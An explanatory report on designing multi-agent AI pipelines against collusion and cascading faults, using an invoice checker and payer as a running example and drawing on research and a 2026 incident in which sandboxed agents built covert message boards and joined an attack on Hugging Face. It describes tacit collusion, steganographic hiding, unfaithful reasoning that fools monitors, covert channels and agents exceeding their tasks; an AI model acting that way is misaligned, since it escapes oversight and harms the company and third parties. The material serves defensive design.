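In an explicit agreement, the payer might offer not to hold the checker's approvals if the checker stops querying its payments, and the checker might accept. In tacit collusion, the payer holds fewer approvals and the checker asks fewer questions without either proposing it, and each carries on because the other does. Agents can also hide an agreement inside messages that look like ordinary work, which is a form of steganography. Yang and colleagues point out that when two agents coordinate this way, the fact that they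 agree is no longer independent evidence.

Tacit collusion depends on agents expecting to gain from it later. Suppose the payer earns five points for stopping a bad invoice, but doing so ends a tacit arrangement that would earn it one point on every later invoice. If the payer values a point on each invoice at a fraction d of a point on the one before, the arrangement is worth d/(1 − d) points. When d is 0.9, that is nine points, so the payer lets the bad invoice through. When d is 0.5, it is one point, so the payer stops the invoice. The two choices are worth the same when d is 5/6. If neither agent remembers earlier invoices, neither can reward or punish the other for what it did on them, so the arrangement is worth nothing.

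### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued for years that designers can make collusion fail even among AI systems far more capable than people. He disputes the assumption that such systems would inevitably side with one another, which would make it useless to have one check another. His paper *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. The table applies them to the checker and payer.

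| Condition | Does it hold for the checker and payer? |
|---|---|
| Many agents would have to take part | No, two are enough |
| One refusal spoils the plan | Yes, either can stop a payment |
| The agents have different histories and aims | Only if the company uses different models and scores them differently |
| Information flows through a few limited channels | Mostly, if messages have fixed fields |
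| Each decision stands alone, and agents see little of what others do | No, they handle 1,000 invoices a month and can see each other's responses |
| The agents don't share knowledge of their strategic situation | Partly, since neither needs to know how the company scores the other |

Drexler thinks these conditions are practical because good designs tend to meet them anyway. It makes sense to have several different systems propose answers and several critics challenge those answers, and any one critic can expose a deception. It also makes sense to start a fixed model fresh on each problem, so it has no history to build on.

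Critics reply that very capable agents would find ways to collude even through limited channels. They argue that agents can gain from cooperating even if their goals differ, and that agents who predict one another well enough can each cooperate because they expect the others to. Drexler answers that this argument would have to hold for every possible arrangement of systems, while he needs only some arrangements in which collusion fails. He adds that a system clever enough to infer that similar systems exist would also infer that different ones exist, including AI critics with opposing aims, and would see that collusion was risky.

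This is a fair reply to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but it is less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether a particular arrangement works.

Copies of one model pose a harder problem, because they may coordinate without any channel. If the checker and payer are copies, each can expect the other to reason as it does, and both may become lenient in the same way. Drexler accepts that copies will "collude" in the trivial sense of giving the same answer to the same input, so a designer should count them as one source of information. But he argues that some limits still work on them. Copies that can't communicate can't coordinate on anything that requires new shared knowledge, and copies without a common clock can't time their actions together. An auditor can also rerun a copy from a saved state many times with different inputs, which makes deception harder to sustain. Many jobs,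 such as proposing and criticizing, don't require copies.

Adding agents makes collusion harder only if it requires all of them to take part. If any of three checkers can stop a payment, all three must collude to let a bad one through. But if any one of them can approve a payment alone, a dishonest payer needs only one partner, and adding checkers gives it more potential partners.

The Cooperative AI Foundation still wants to fund research on what makes collusion easier or harder, including the number of agents and how similar they are. Some of the best evidence so far comes from simulated markets.

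### Sellers that keep prices high without talking

In these experiments, AI agents sell competing products and repeatedly set their prices. The benchmark is the Nash price, at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could reach higher prices without communicating. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), those programs often needed long training and competitors could exploit them, but language models avoid these barriers. Researchers therefore asked whether language models would also reach higher prices without communicating.

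AI agents can collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers and their patience, data and size. Patience is the weight an agent gives to future profits.

| Sellers | Price above the Nash price |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
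| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| Two patient models, one over twice the size of the other | 21% |

The results support Drexler's point about numbers only for four or more sellers, since three sellers kept prices higher than two did. They support his point about diversity only for some kinds of difference. A difference in patience halved the markup, but a difference in size had almost no effect. Pairing a language model with one of the older learning programs prevented sustained coordination, because the program couldn't interpret the model's cooperative signals. A company that replaces its payer with a smaller model from the same family would probably gain little protection.

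Agents can collude even when they have different jobs. *Institutional AI* describes research in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

A seller that keeps prices high earns more for its owner, and only the customers lose. The checker and payer, however, work for the same company, which loses if they collude, so the market results may overstate how readily they would collude.

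### Coworkers with a private channel

*Colosseum* tests agents that are supposed to cooperate, for example by dividing up software tickets. Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, presented it the same way as the public one, and left the rest of their instructions unchanged. In a second version, they also told the two agents to maximize their own combined reward. They ran both versions with 19 models and compared the results with those of teams that had only the public channel.

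| Number of models in which | Not told to collude | Told to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair gained on its teammates | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The judge's collusion score rose by at least one point out of five | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Any gain above zero counted, so chance alone would produce a result close to 11 of 19 models. Averaged over all the models, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points, a statistically significant increase, but did not reliably raise the pair's advantage. The paper's summary still describes most of the models as having a propensity to collude.

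Even the increase in collusive talk may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job it is good at and suggests that its partner pick another to "avoid duplicates". Models with higher scores also tended to write more. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

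They did find a significant gain for one model, GPT-4.1 mini, when they increased its test from 10 random set-ups to 50. They had chosen it for the larger test because it already showed a large effect, so the result is a reason to test each model separately, not a sign that most would collude.

In a simulated hospital, some groups of agents were told to collude by favoring themselves without changing the hospital's overall performance. Groups that included the agent controlling shared supplies usually gained an advantage, and overall performance stayed near its normal level. Groups without that agent were less successful. In the invoice pipeline, the payer is in the most similar position, and it could collude while the number of invoices paid on time still looked healthy.

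### Messages that mislead

Earlier research focused on hidden messages. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues studied secret collusion, in which agents hide information in innocent-looking text, and other researchers trained pairs of models to send and receive such text. Nakamura and colleagues object that this work examines the tactics of collusion more than how models behave. Experiments with trained pairs can show that hidden messages are possible, but not how often ordinary agents would use them.

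Agents can also mislead a reader without hiding anything or saying anything false. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents to make others believe false rumors about six real news events, using only posts labeled as true or not rumors. The team selected and ordered the posts, and separate accounts published them. Other agents, acting as neutral analysts, then had to work out what had happened.

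The analysts adopted the false story 74.4% of the time on average across eight commercial models, and 70.6% across six open ones. When a single agent did the whole team's work on one of the events, the success rate fell from 77.0% to 26.8%, so much of the effect came from coordination. Judges who relied on several analysts' reports also accepted the false story more than half the time.

The agents were told to collude, so the percentages measure how easily the analysts were misled, not how often agents would try to collude on their own. The models are also old. The most resistant model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, adopted the false story 42.4% of the time, compared with 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. Hu and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible. Their results for open models fit that conclusion, but they note that the commercial models showed the opposite trend.

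In the pipeline, the checker might tell the payer that the supplier has been reliable for six years, that the amount matches the order and that the last ten invoices were fine. All three statements could be true even if the bank account on the invoice changed yesterday. The five lines that code writes for the payer guard against this omission by reporting the account change whether or not the checker mentions it.

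### Remove the channel, narrow it, read it or change the incentives

Removing a channel prevents agreements that need words, but agents can still collude tacitly, and the removal can also eliminate evidence of collusion. In *Colosseum*, talk of favoring the pair was easier to detect than any change in what the agents did, so someone reading the channel might have had a warning before any damage. When agents set prices without communicating, investigators have only the prices as evidence. If the agents find another way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did with an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, the company may not know where to look.

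Narrowing the channel makes it harder for agents to bargain, but small messages add up. An invoice record with three fields holds about 44 bits. An agent that makes just one yes-or-no choice on each of 1,000 invoices a month can still send 1,000 bits, roughly enough for 150 words. A narrow channel is therefore much safer if the agents start each invoice with no memory of earlier ones.

A company can also keep the private channel open and monitor it. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents to favor themselves, and had another copy of the model read their private messages and report any deals on the public channel. The pair's advantage fell by 89%, from 3.80 to 0.42 points. In a separate test, agents repeated a false claim about when a colleague was available. Giving every agent a reliable record of the colleague's calendar cut the number who believed the claim from 8 of 40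 to none.

Reading the channel works only if the agents write what they mean. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the written reasoning of nine pricing models with their behavior. The most collusive model openly stated its intent to cooperate, but its written reasoning did not match how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its behavior still kept prices above the Nash level. A reviewer could therefore read an honest account of each decision and find no plan to collude, because the agents did not need one to keep prices high.

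*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) proposes examining models' internal activity as well as their messages. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*. Before replying, 86% of colluding agents had internal representations of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. Their detection method, which needs no labeled examples, separated the colluding pair from the other agents in 99% of the runs it flagged, though it couldn't tell which of the two groups was colluding. Such methods require access to a model's internals, which companies usually don't have when they rent a model through an interface. Researchers still need to show that these methods can detect collusion that agents weren't asked to engage in.

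Changing the incentives can reduce the reason to collude, so it can work against tacit patterns too. In the earlier calculation, doubling the reward for stopping a bad invoice to ten points raises the break-even value of d from 5/6 to 10/11, so a payer with a d of 0.9 would stop the invoice. Instructions also made a large difference in *Colosseum*, where telling the pair to favor itself raised the number of models with clearly more collusive talk from 2 to 15. But a payer rewarded only for stopping invoices will hold too many, so the company should score it on both good and bad test invoices for which the right answer is known.

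### What the checker and payer may exchange

The payer needs the checker's approval, and when the checker holds a payment, someone has to resolve the hold. The simplest way would be to let the two agents discuss it in free text. If this settled half of the 2,400 holds placed on the payer's payments each year, and each would otherwise cost $5 to resolve, it would save $6,000 a year.

The risk is that they settle too many. In the earlier example, there were four frauds a year of $12,400 each, and a payer with the five lines of context stopped 70% of them. If the payer no longer held any of the checker's approvals, the expected annual loss would rise by $34,720, from $14,880 to $49,600. Closing the free-text channel cost $6,000, so even if it prevented collusion completely, it would pay for itself only if the chance of such collusion in a year were above about 17%. *Colosseum* gives no good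 reason to think the chance is that high for agents that nobody has told to collude. If a monitor reduced the harm by 89%, as in *Colosseum*'s test, closing the channel would save at most another $3,800, which is less than it cost.

Collusion alone is therefore a weak reason to ban free text between these two agents. Planted instructions are a better one, because the checker's words could carry a supplier's sentence to the payer. The company can avoid both problems by having code settle the holds:

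- **Approval:** the checker sends an approval and a reference to the invoice record. Code releases approvals once an hour, in order of invoice number, so their timing and order can't carry a signal.
- **Hold:** the payer picks a reason from a list, such as "account changed" or "goods not received". The reason goes to code, not to the checker.
- **New facts:** code looks for a relevant fact in the company's records, such as a delivery that arrived this morning. If it finds one, it adds the fact to the payer's instructions and the payer decides again. Otherwise the hold goes to a person.
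- **Memory:** both agents start each invoice with an empty context, and code gives them the past payments they need.

The checker can send the payer information, but the payer can't make the checker an offer or answer one. The checker could still infer some holds from the list of paid invoices, but because it has no memory, it can't retaliate on the next invoice. People can read every message in the log, and each message has one fixed meaning, so software can count the messages and flag changes.

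The company should track how often the payer holds invoices that the company knows are bad. If that share falls month to month while the bad invoices stay equally hard to spot, some memory has probably survived, perhaps in a shared file or cache. The company can test this by running a new copy of the payer without access to that memory, which should hold more of the bad invoices. If the new copy is just as lenient, the company should check how it scores the two agents, and then whether they share a blind spot.

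## Containing a failure with bulkheads

Even with fixed messages and no memory of earlier invoices, the checker and payer will sometimes let a bad payment through. The company therefore also has to limit how much any one fault can cost.

Shipbuilders divide the inside of a ship with watertight walls called bulkheads, so that a hole in the hull floods one compartment and not the whole ship. O'Reilly's *Bulkheads*, an excerpt from the software engineer Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, applies this principle of "damage containment" to computers. The simplest version is to run several independent servers, so that a hardware failure in one can't affect the others.

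### Separate pools

Services that look independent may still share a resource. Nygard's slides *Failure Comes in Flavors* describe two services, Foo and Bar, that both depend on a third, Baz. A surge of demand in Foo can use up Baz's capacity and leave none for Bar. If engineers split Baz's servers into one pool for Foo and one for Bar, the surge harms only Foo, and they can restart either pool without touching the other.

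The same thing can happen inside one program, which has a limited number of connections. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* describes a program that calls several services from a single pool of connections. Suppose it has 30 connections and sends three requests a second to a service that has stopped responding. If each request waits at least ten seconds, all 30 connections are stuck within ten seconds, and the program can't reach the healthy services either. If it instead reserves ten connections for each of three services, 20 stay available for the other two.

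Agents compete for shared quotas. For example, a reading agent that keeps rereading a 900-page PDF can use up the company's allowance of tokens per minute and leave the checking agent unable to work. Giving each agent a separate allowance prevents this.

### How retries turn a small fault into a large one

A program that gets no answer usually tries again. This works well when faults are brief and rare, but it adds work to a service that is already overloaded. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives an example in which a request passes through five layers of software on its way to a database, and each layer tries three times. If the database starts failing, the attempts multiply at each layer, so one request becomes 3⁵, or 243.

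Retrying failed requests can keep an outage going after its cause is gone. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache answers 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times its capacity, and retries can keep it overloaded. The researchers found 21 outages of this general type in public incident reports, though some reports were too vague for them to be certain. Retries sustained more than half of the outages, and engineers usually had to turn away work to recover. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by Amazon employees, adds that such failures are rare because ordinary protections stop most faults in the public cloud.

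A circuit breaker is software that stops calls to a failing service. As Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* explains, it normally lets calls through and counts recent failures. If the count passes a threshold, the breaker "opens" and immediately rejects every call. After a set time it lets a trial call through, then goes back to letting calls through if the trial succeeds and opens again if it fails.

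Amazon's engineers are wary of circuit breakers because a system that switches between two modes is hard to test and can take longer to recover. They prefer to retry at only one layer, wait longer after each attempt, and add a random delay so that programs don't all retry at once. They also give each program a budget of retries, and limit it to retrying at a fixed rate when the budget runs out.

In the invoice pipeline, if the reader, matcher and checker each try three times, one unreadable scan causes 27 attempts, and each may use tokens. Only the reader should retry. The payer needs another safeguard, because a payment may have gone through even if the bank's reply never arrived. Code should give each payment an identifier based on its invoice record, and the bank's interface should ignore a second request with the same identifier. This wouldn't have caught the smudged invoice, because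 the pipeline created a new record for it.

### Cells and shuffled pairs

The Amazon Web Services guide *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) applies bulkheads to a whole service. A cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers and data, that handles a fixed share of customers. A simple router sends each request to the customer's cell. With ten equal cells, a faulty update or a request that crashes the software affects about 10% of customers. Engineers can try each update in one cell before releasing it to the rest.

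AWS asks designers whether they would rather have 100% of customers see a 5% failure rate, or 5% of customers see a 100% failure rate. For payments, the second is better. The same number of payments go wrong either way, but when the failures are concentrated in a few suppliers, the company will notice sooner and has fewer suppliers to investigate.

Overlapping groups can confine a crash even more tightly. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* describes eight workers (servers, for example) and a customer whose requests crash any worker that handles them. If the workers aren't divided into groups, the requests crash all eight in turn. If they are divided into four fixed pairs, the requests crash one pair, which cuts off every customer assigned to it, a quarter of the total.

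Shuffle sharding instead gives each customer one of the 28 possible pairs (8 × 7 / 2). If customers are spread evenly over these pairs, the crash affects them as follows.

| Workers shared with the bad customer | Number of pairs | Share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 3.6% |
| One | 12 | 42.9% |
| None | 15 | 53.6% |

Only 1 customer in 28 loses both workers. The 43% who lose one keep their service only if their software retries with the other worker and that worker can handle the extra load. Amazon's address service, Route 53, uses the same method, assigning each customer domain four of 2,048 virtual servers. This gives about 730 billion combinations, enough to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers.

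### An outage that crossed the divisions

Dividing a system protects it only against faults in the parts that are divided. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how an outage in October 2025 spread past several such divisions.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services rely on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly wrote plans listing which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, applied them. AWS ran the copies independently in three Availability Zones, separate parts of a region, so that updates would continue if one zone failed. But all three copies worked from the same series of plans and wrote to the same DNS record.

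On the night of October 19, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the plan, a newer one was in use, and it overwrote that one. A second Enactor, which was deleting outdated plans, then deleted the one that had just gone live. This left DynamoDB's main address in northern Virginia empty, and none of the three Enactors could repair it. Engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the record.

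The trouble continued after the database recovered. The system that manages AWS's rented servers had lost its leases on many physical machines and now tried to renew them. There were so many that leases expired before the system could finish renewing them, which added more work to its queue. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and some services did not fully recover until the following afternoon or later.

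Separate regions contained the failure better than separate zones. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But Redshift, a data-analysis service, had a defect that made it look up users in Virginia, so for about an hour and a half some customers in every region couldn't run queries.

AWS's Support Center switched to its backup in another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users because a system holding account information sent it invalid responses. Engineers had designed the Support Center to bypass that system if its responses failed, but the Support Center accepted responses that arrived and were wrong, which is the failure most relevant to agents.

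### Ten cells for the invoice pipeline

Suppose the company runs ten copies of its six-agent pipeline. Each copy, or cell, has its own memory, bank credential, token budget and batch of invoices, and its agents can't access those of any other cell.

Ordinary code should assign invoices to cells by supplier. AWS advises dividing work where the parts interact least, and a duplicate invoice has to be compared with its original. If the code assigned invoices at random, nine in ten duplicates would go to a cell whose list of paid invoices didn't include the original. With 12 duplicates a year at $12,400 each, and a checker that stops 90% of the duplicates it can compare with their originals, random assignment would cost about $120,500 a year more than assignment by supplier.

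Each cell also needs a daily spending limit. The company pays 1,000 invoices a month, or about 50 per working day, so each cell pays an average of five. If invoices arrive at random, a cell must be able to pay 11 a day to avoid delays on at least 99% of days. At $12,400 each, that is a daily limit of $136,400. A single pipeline handling all the invoices would need room for only 67, or $830,800, because random variation is proportionally smaller at higher volume.

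The table shows the most the company could lose in a day if the checks on individual payments failed. The company has $2 million in the bank.

| Design | A fault stays in one cell | The same fault hits every cell |
|---|---|---|
| One pipeline, no daily limit | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| One pipeline, daily limit | $830,800 | $830,800 |
| Ten cells, a limit on each | $136,400 | $1,364,000 |
| Ten cells, a limit on each and on the total | $136,400 | $830,800 |

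For the single pipeline, both columns give the loss from a fault anywhere in it. Ten cells with no overall limit could lose more in a day than one pipeline with a limit, because each cell has spare room for its own busy days. Compartments in the style of *Release It!* therefore need an overall limit too. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends nesting limits, from the sealed workspace of a single agent up to the risk the whole organization will accept.

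These figures assume that someone stops the fault within a day. If stopping it took three days, one cell could lose $409,200. The bank, or code that no agent can change, should enforce the limits.

### Stopping a cell and undoing its work

To stop a cell, the company should cancel the cell's bank credential, pause its agents and hold new invoices from its suppliers. It shouldn't send those invoices to the other cells, because an invoice that caused the fault would cause it there too, like a request that crashes one worker after another.

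Stopping only the agent that made the mistake is often not enough. *Airlock* tested this with scripted agents, one of which produced bad data. Canceling that agent prevented all further harmful actions in only 12 of 42 runs, because other agents had already read its output. Canceling every agent worked in all 42 runs but saved none of the unfinished work at risk. Airlock's software, which records what each agent reads and pauses only those the bad data has reached, also worked in all 42 and kept a median of 83% of that work. A company can combine the two approaches by stopping the whole cell first, then using its reading log to decide which invoices to release.

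Undoing a cell's work is harder than stopping the cell, partly because some actions cannot truly be reversed. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's changes.

| What the cell did | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| Saved notes and records | Restore a copy from before the first bad entry |
| Prepared a payment | Cancel it |
| Sent a payment | Ask for the money back, which may fail |
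| Emailed a supplier | Send a correction |

Asking for the money back is an example of compensation, an action that makes up for an earlier one without erasing it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) connects this approach to the saga, a database method from 1987. Software can't safely guess which actions need compensation. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes a tool has no side effects if the system can't find a compensating action for it. That assumption would be wrong for an unlabeled payment tool. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that a widely used set of tool labels can mark a tool as destructive but doesn't specify how to reverse its effects, what that would cost or how long reversal remains possible.

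It is better to delay actions that are hard to reverse. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes an agent's file changes in a temporary copy and holds its external actions in an outbox. When the task is finished, the software checks everything together and either releases it or discards it. It stopped all 45 risky workflows the researchers tried, while defenses modeled on existing ones stopped 14. The researchers built those workflows around five kinds of risk that their rules addressed, so the result doesn't show how the software would handle a risk they hadn't thought of. Once the software has released a payment, it can only keep a record to help someone recover the money.

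A one-day outbox would cause few late payments in the invoice pipeline, because many suppliers allow 30 days and the company can approve most invoices a day early. If someone spots a fault within that day, the $136,400 is still in the bank.

Separate cells make it easier to undo work, because restoring one cell's memory doesn't disturb the others. But *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents act at once, reversing one agent's actions may require coordinating with the rest. Rerunning work can also repeat actions that have already affected the outside world. In *Airlock*'s tests, a framework that restarts from a saved point repeated 25 such actions. Before a cell reruns its invoices, code should therefore compare them with the bank's list of completed payments.

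The company should also find the cause before restarting the cell. During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents that were supposed to be isolated used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. As *Airlock* recounts, OpenAI stopped the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built another board within two days.

### What the cells cost

The most familiar drawback of bulkheads is idle capacity, because one compartment can't use another's spare capacity. A company that rents its models by the token pays little for idle agents, but money in separate bank accounts also sits idle. If each cell keeps its full daily limit in its own account, the ten cells need $1,364,000 in total, compared with $830,800 for a single pipeline. At 4% interest, the extra $533,200 costs about $21,300 a year.

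Confining a fault to one cell could save up to $694,400 in a day. The reserve would therefore pay for itself if the yearly chance of such a fault were above about 3%, before counting the work of running ten pipelines. The company could avoid the reserve by having the bank enforce ten limits on one account, but then every cell would depend on that account.

Bulkheads also keep corrections from spreading between cells. Suppose a new fraud costs $12,400 each time it succeeds and keeps working on a cell until someone corrects that cell. A single pipeline might lose $12,400 before the company fixed it, while ten cells that learned separately could lose $124,000. Letting the agents share corrections directly would reopen a channel between cells, so a person should review each correction and release it to one cell first, then to the others. This takes longer, but a mistaken correction reaches only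 a tenth of the suppliers before anyone notices.

Assigning work by supplier reduces this problem, because most of what a reader learns about a supplier's invoices is useful only in that supplier's cell.

### Faults that look like normal work

Bulkheads and circuit breakers were built for overload and crashes, which usually produce errors that software can count. But an agent can also fail by sending a plausible false message. In *Airlock*'s tests with real language models, an agent that read a corrupted room booking accepted it in every run, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. The false booking looked like any other, so a breaker that counted errors would not have tripped.

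A breaker for agents needs to count something closer to the harm. Suppose the checker normally rejects 2% of invoices, and the breaker stops a cell after three rejections in a day. If each of ten cells handles five invoices a day, chance alone would stop one of the ten cells about once every five years. The breaker would catch a reader that had started misreading amounts, but not a false claim that the checker also believed. The company should therefore also stop any cell that approves a test invoice known to be bad.

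Shuffle sharding can make this kind of failure worse. Imagine the eight workers are agents with lasting memories, and a supplier plants a false note in both of its agents. With four fixed pairs, the note can affect the quarter of suppliers who use that pair. With shuffled pairs, it can affect every supplier whose pair includes at least one of the two agents, which is 13 of the 28 possible pairs, or 46%. The overlap that keeps service running after a crash also lets a false message spread. AWS advises against shuffling across cells because cells shouldn't share state, so the invoice company should assign each supplier to just one cell.

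Cells that run the same model share its flaws, so a planted instruction that works on one will probably work on all ten. Walls between the cells can't prevent this if an attacker sends the same invoice to each. If several cells reach their limits or fail the same test on a single day, the company should stop all payments and look for what the cells have in common, such as a model update, the supplier file or the router.

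## Checking that separated agents are separate, and testing the design

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them as separate as the invoice company's ten cells. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit flaws in software, and each one worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer. On July 8, one agent left a message where others could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By July 13, they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

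The agents communicated through a store of software packages, which every sandbox could reach because agents sometimes need to install software. Its makers had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another, so agents could see traces of each other's downloads before any of them tried to communicate. A diagram of the test would have shown no links between agents, even though the store connected them all.

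Agents had already used the store in this way. According to OpenAI's technical report, an earlier board began in May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it. The agents built that board using the login that OpenAI had given them all for installing software, so they needed no security flaw. In early July, OpenAI took the store offline, removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the weak points it knew about and rebuilt the store, which erased the board. Testing resumed on July 7. By the evening of July 8, agents had set up at least two new boards in the same store by different methods, and Wijk and colleagues mainly studied the busiest one. After the attack, OpenAI removed the store from that environment.

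Erasing the board did not reset everything, because the model behind July's main board had trained while the earlier board existed. So a company that trains its invoice agents on past logs should count those logs as a channel.

Once the agents could communicate, they formed a topology that nobody had designed. One agent began handing out work, and of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received tasks from it, directly or through other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it.

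Agents sometimes accepted authorization from other agents that had no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because acting against Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and continued. But agents also used the board to raise sound objections. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea.

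### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of model use for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read dates from July 7 or later. The analysis did not cover the May board, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards.

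The investigators couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity, and they depended on OpenAI for data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had records of about 1,300 agent runs, most of them too long for a person to read, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably more reliable than the explanations of why agents acted.

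One of their checks would suit any company. They picked 100 messages at random and searched their records for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The invoice company can do the same with 100 messages that its agents received. If it finds no logged action for a message, that message came by a route the company isn't watching.

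OpenAI plans to train its models to "distrust unauthorized instructions" and to make them harder to manipulate through what its technical report calls "non-verified channels". Neither document gives results. Such training might have helped the agent that accepted "GO", though some agents refused to take part in the attack without this training. A company should treat the training as a second line of defense, because it leaves the channel open and the chemistry-lab experiments showed that warnings can also make agents refuse harmless requests.

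### An abandoned wiki

On September 4, 2026, the independent researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described another message board, on a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to their timeline, summarized in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), agents began posting there on May 24 and made about 13,000 edits in the week after June 16. When a moderator started deleting pages, the agents made backup copies. The day after the researchers published, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (Reuters, 2026).

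According to the researchers quoted in Import AI (2026), OpenAI meant these agents to read the internet but not write to it. On this wiki, permission to read turned out to be enough to write, so a list of the agents' permissions would not have shown a channel.

De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analyzed the full record of edits. Each agent spent an hour or two on a timed test with a series of questions and remembered nothing afterward. The pages lasted a median of about 15 days before the moderator deleted them, so an agent on the fourth question could leave its answers for a later agent that was still on the second. Starting each agent with an empty context, as the invoice company does with its checker and payer, doesn't separate it from earlier agents if it can open something they wrote.

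Newcomers also copied what they saw. In 348 cases where the usual wording on a page differed from that in recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page 72% of the time. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can set the convention for everyone later. Their evidence concerns page choices, usernames and wording, so it doesn't show that agents would copy a false fact as readily. It is still a good reason to test claims planted at the start of a shared record as well as later on.

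Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding signs of agents on more and more sites. A company should expect its own list of channels to be incomplete too.

### Listing what agents share

The search for unplanned channels starts with two lists for each agent: everything it can write to or leave a trace in, and everything it can read. One agent has a channel to another wherever it can write to or leave a trace in something the other can read. The most important entries are those both agents can write to and read, because they allow two-way communication.

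With ten cells of six agents, there are 3,540 ordered pairs to compare (60 × 59). There may be only a few dozen shared resources, so it is quicker to list those and note which agents can write to and read from each. Part of the company's list might look like this.

| Shared resource | Who can leave something in it | Who can see it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store of software packages | Any agent that installs software | Every agent | Install software in advance, then remove access |
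| Cache of scanned documents | Readers in every cell | Readers in every cell | Give each cell its own cache |
| Notes on suppliers | Two readers in one cell | The same two readers | Keep, and log each entry |
| Error log | Every agent | Every agent | Let agents write to it but not read it |
| List of paid invoices | Payer | Checker | Keep, with code writing fixed fields |
| Supplier websites | Readers | Anyone online | Block |

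The company should remove any shared resource the job doesn't need and log the use of the rest. Removing a resource is safer than blocking the known ways to misuse it, as the new boards in July showed. The list also has to include indirect routes. If agents can write to a file that a nightly program copies elsewhere, anyone who reads the copy can receive their messages.

### Planting a marker

A list includes only the routes that someone thought of. To look for others, the company can plant a different harmless marker in each agent's context, such as the made-up phrase "heron 5821", so that a marker found elsewhere identifies its source. After several days of test invoices, code searches everything each agent received, wrote or saved for the other agents' markers. Searching only the agents' answers would miss any marker that an agent read but didn't repeat.

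The company should also send one marker through a permitted link. If the search misses that one, its other results mean nothing.

Agents have little reason to pass on a meaningless phrase, so if the phrase doesn't spread, that may show only that they didn't try. In the July incident, the agents most likely to look for help were those that were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer.

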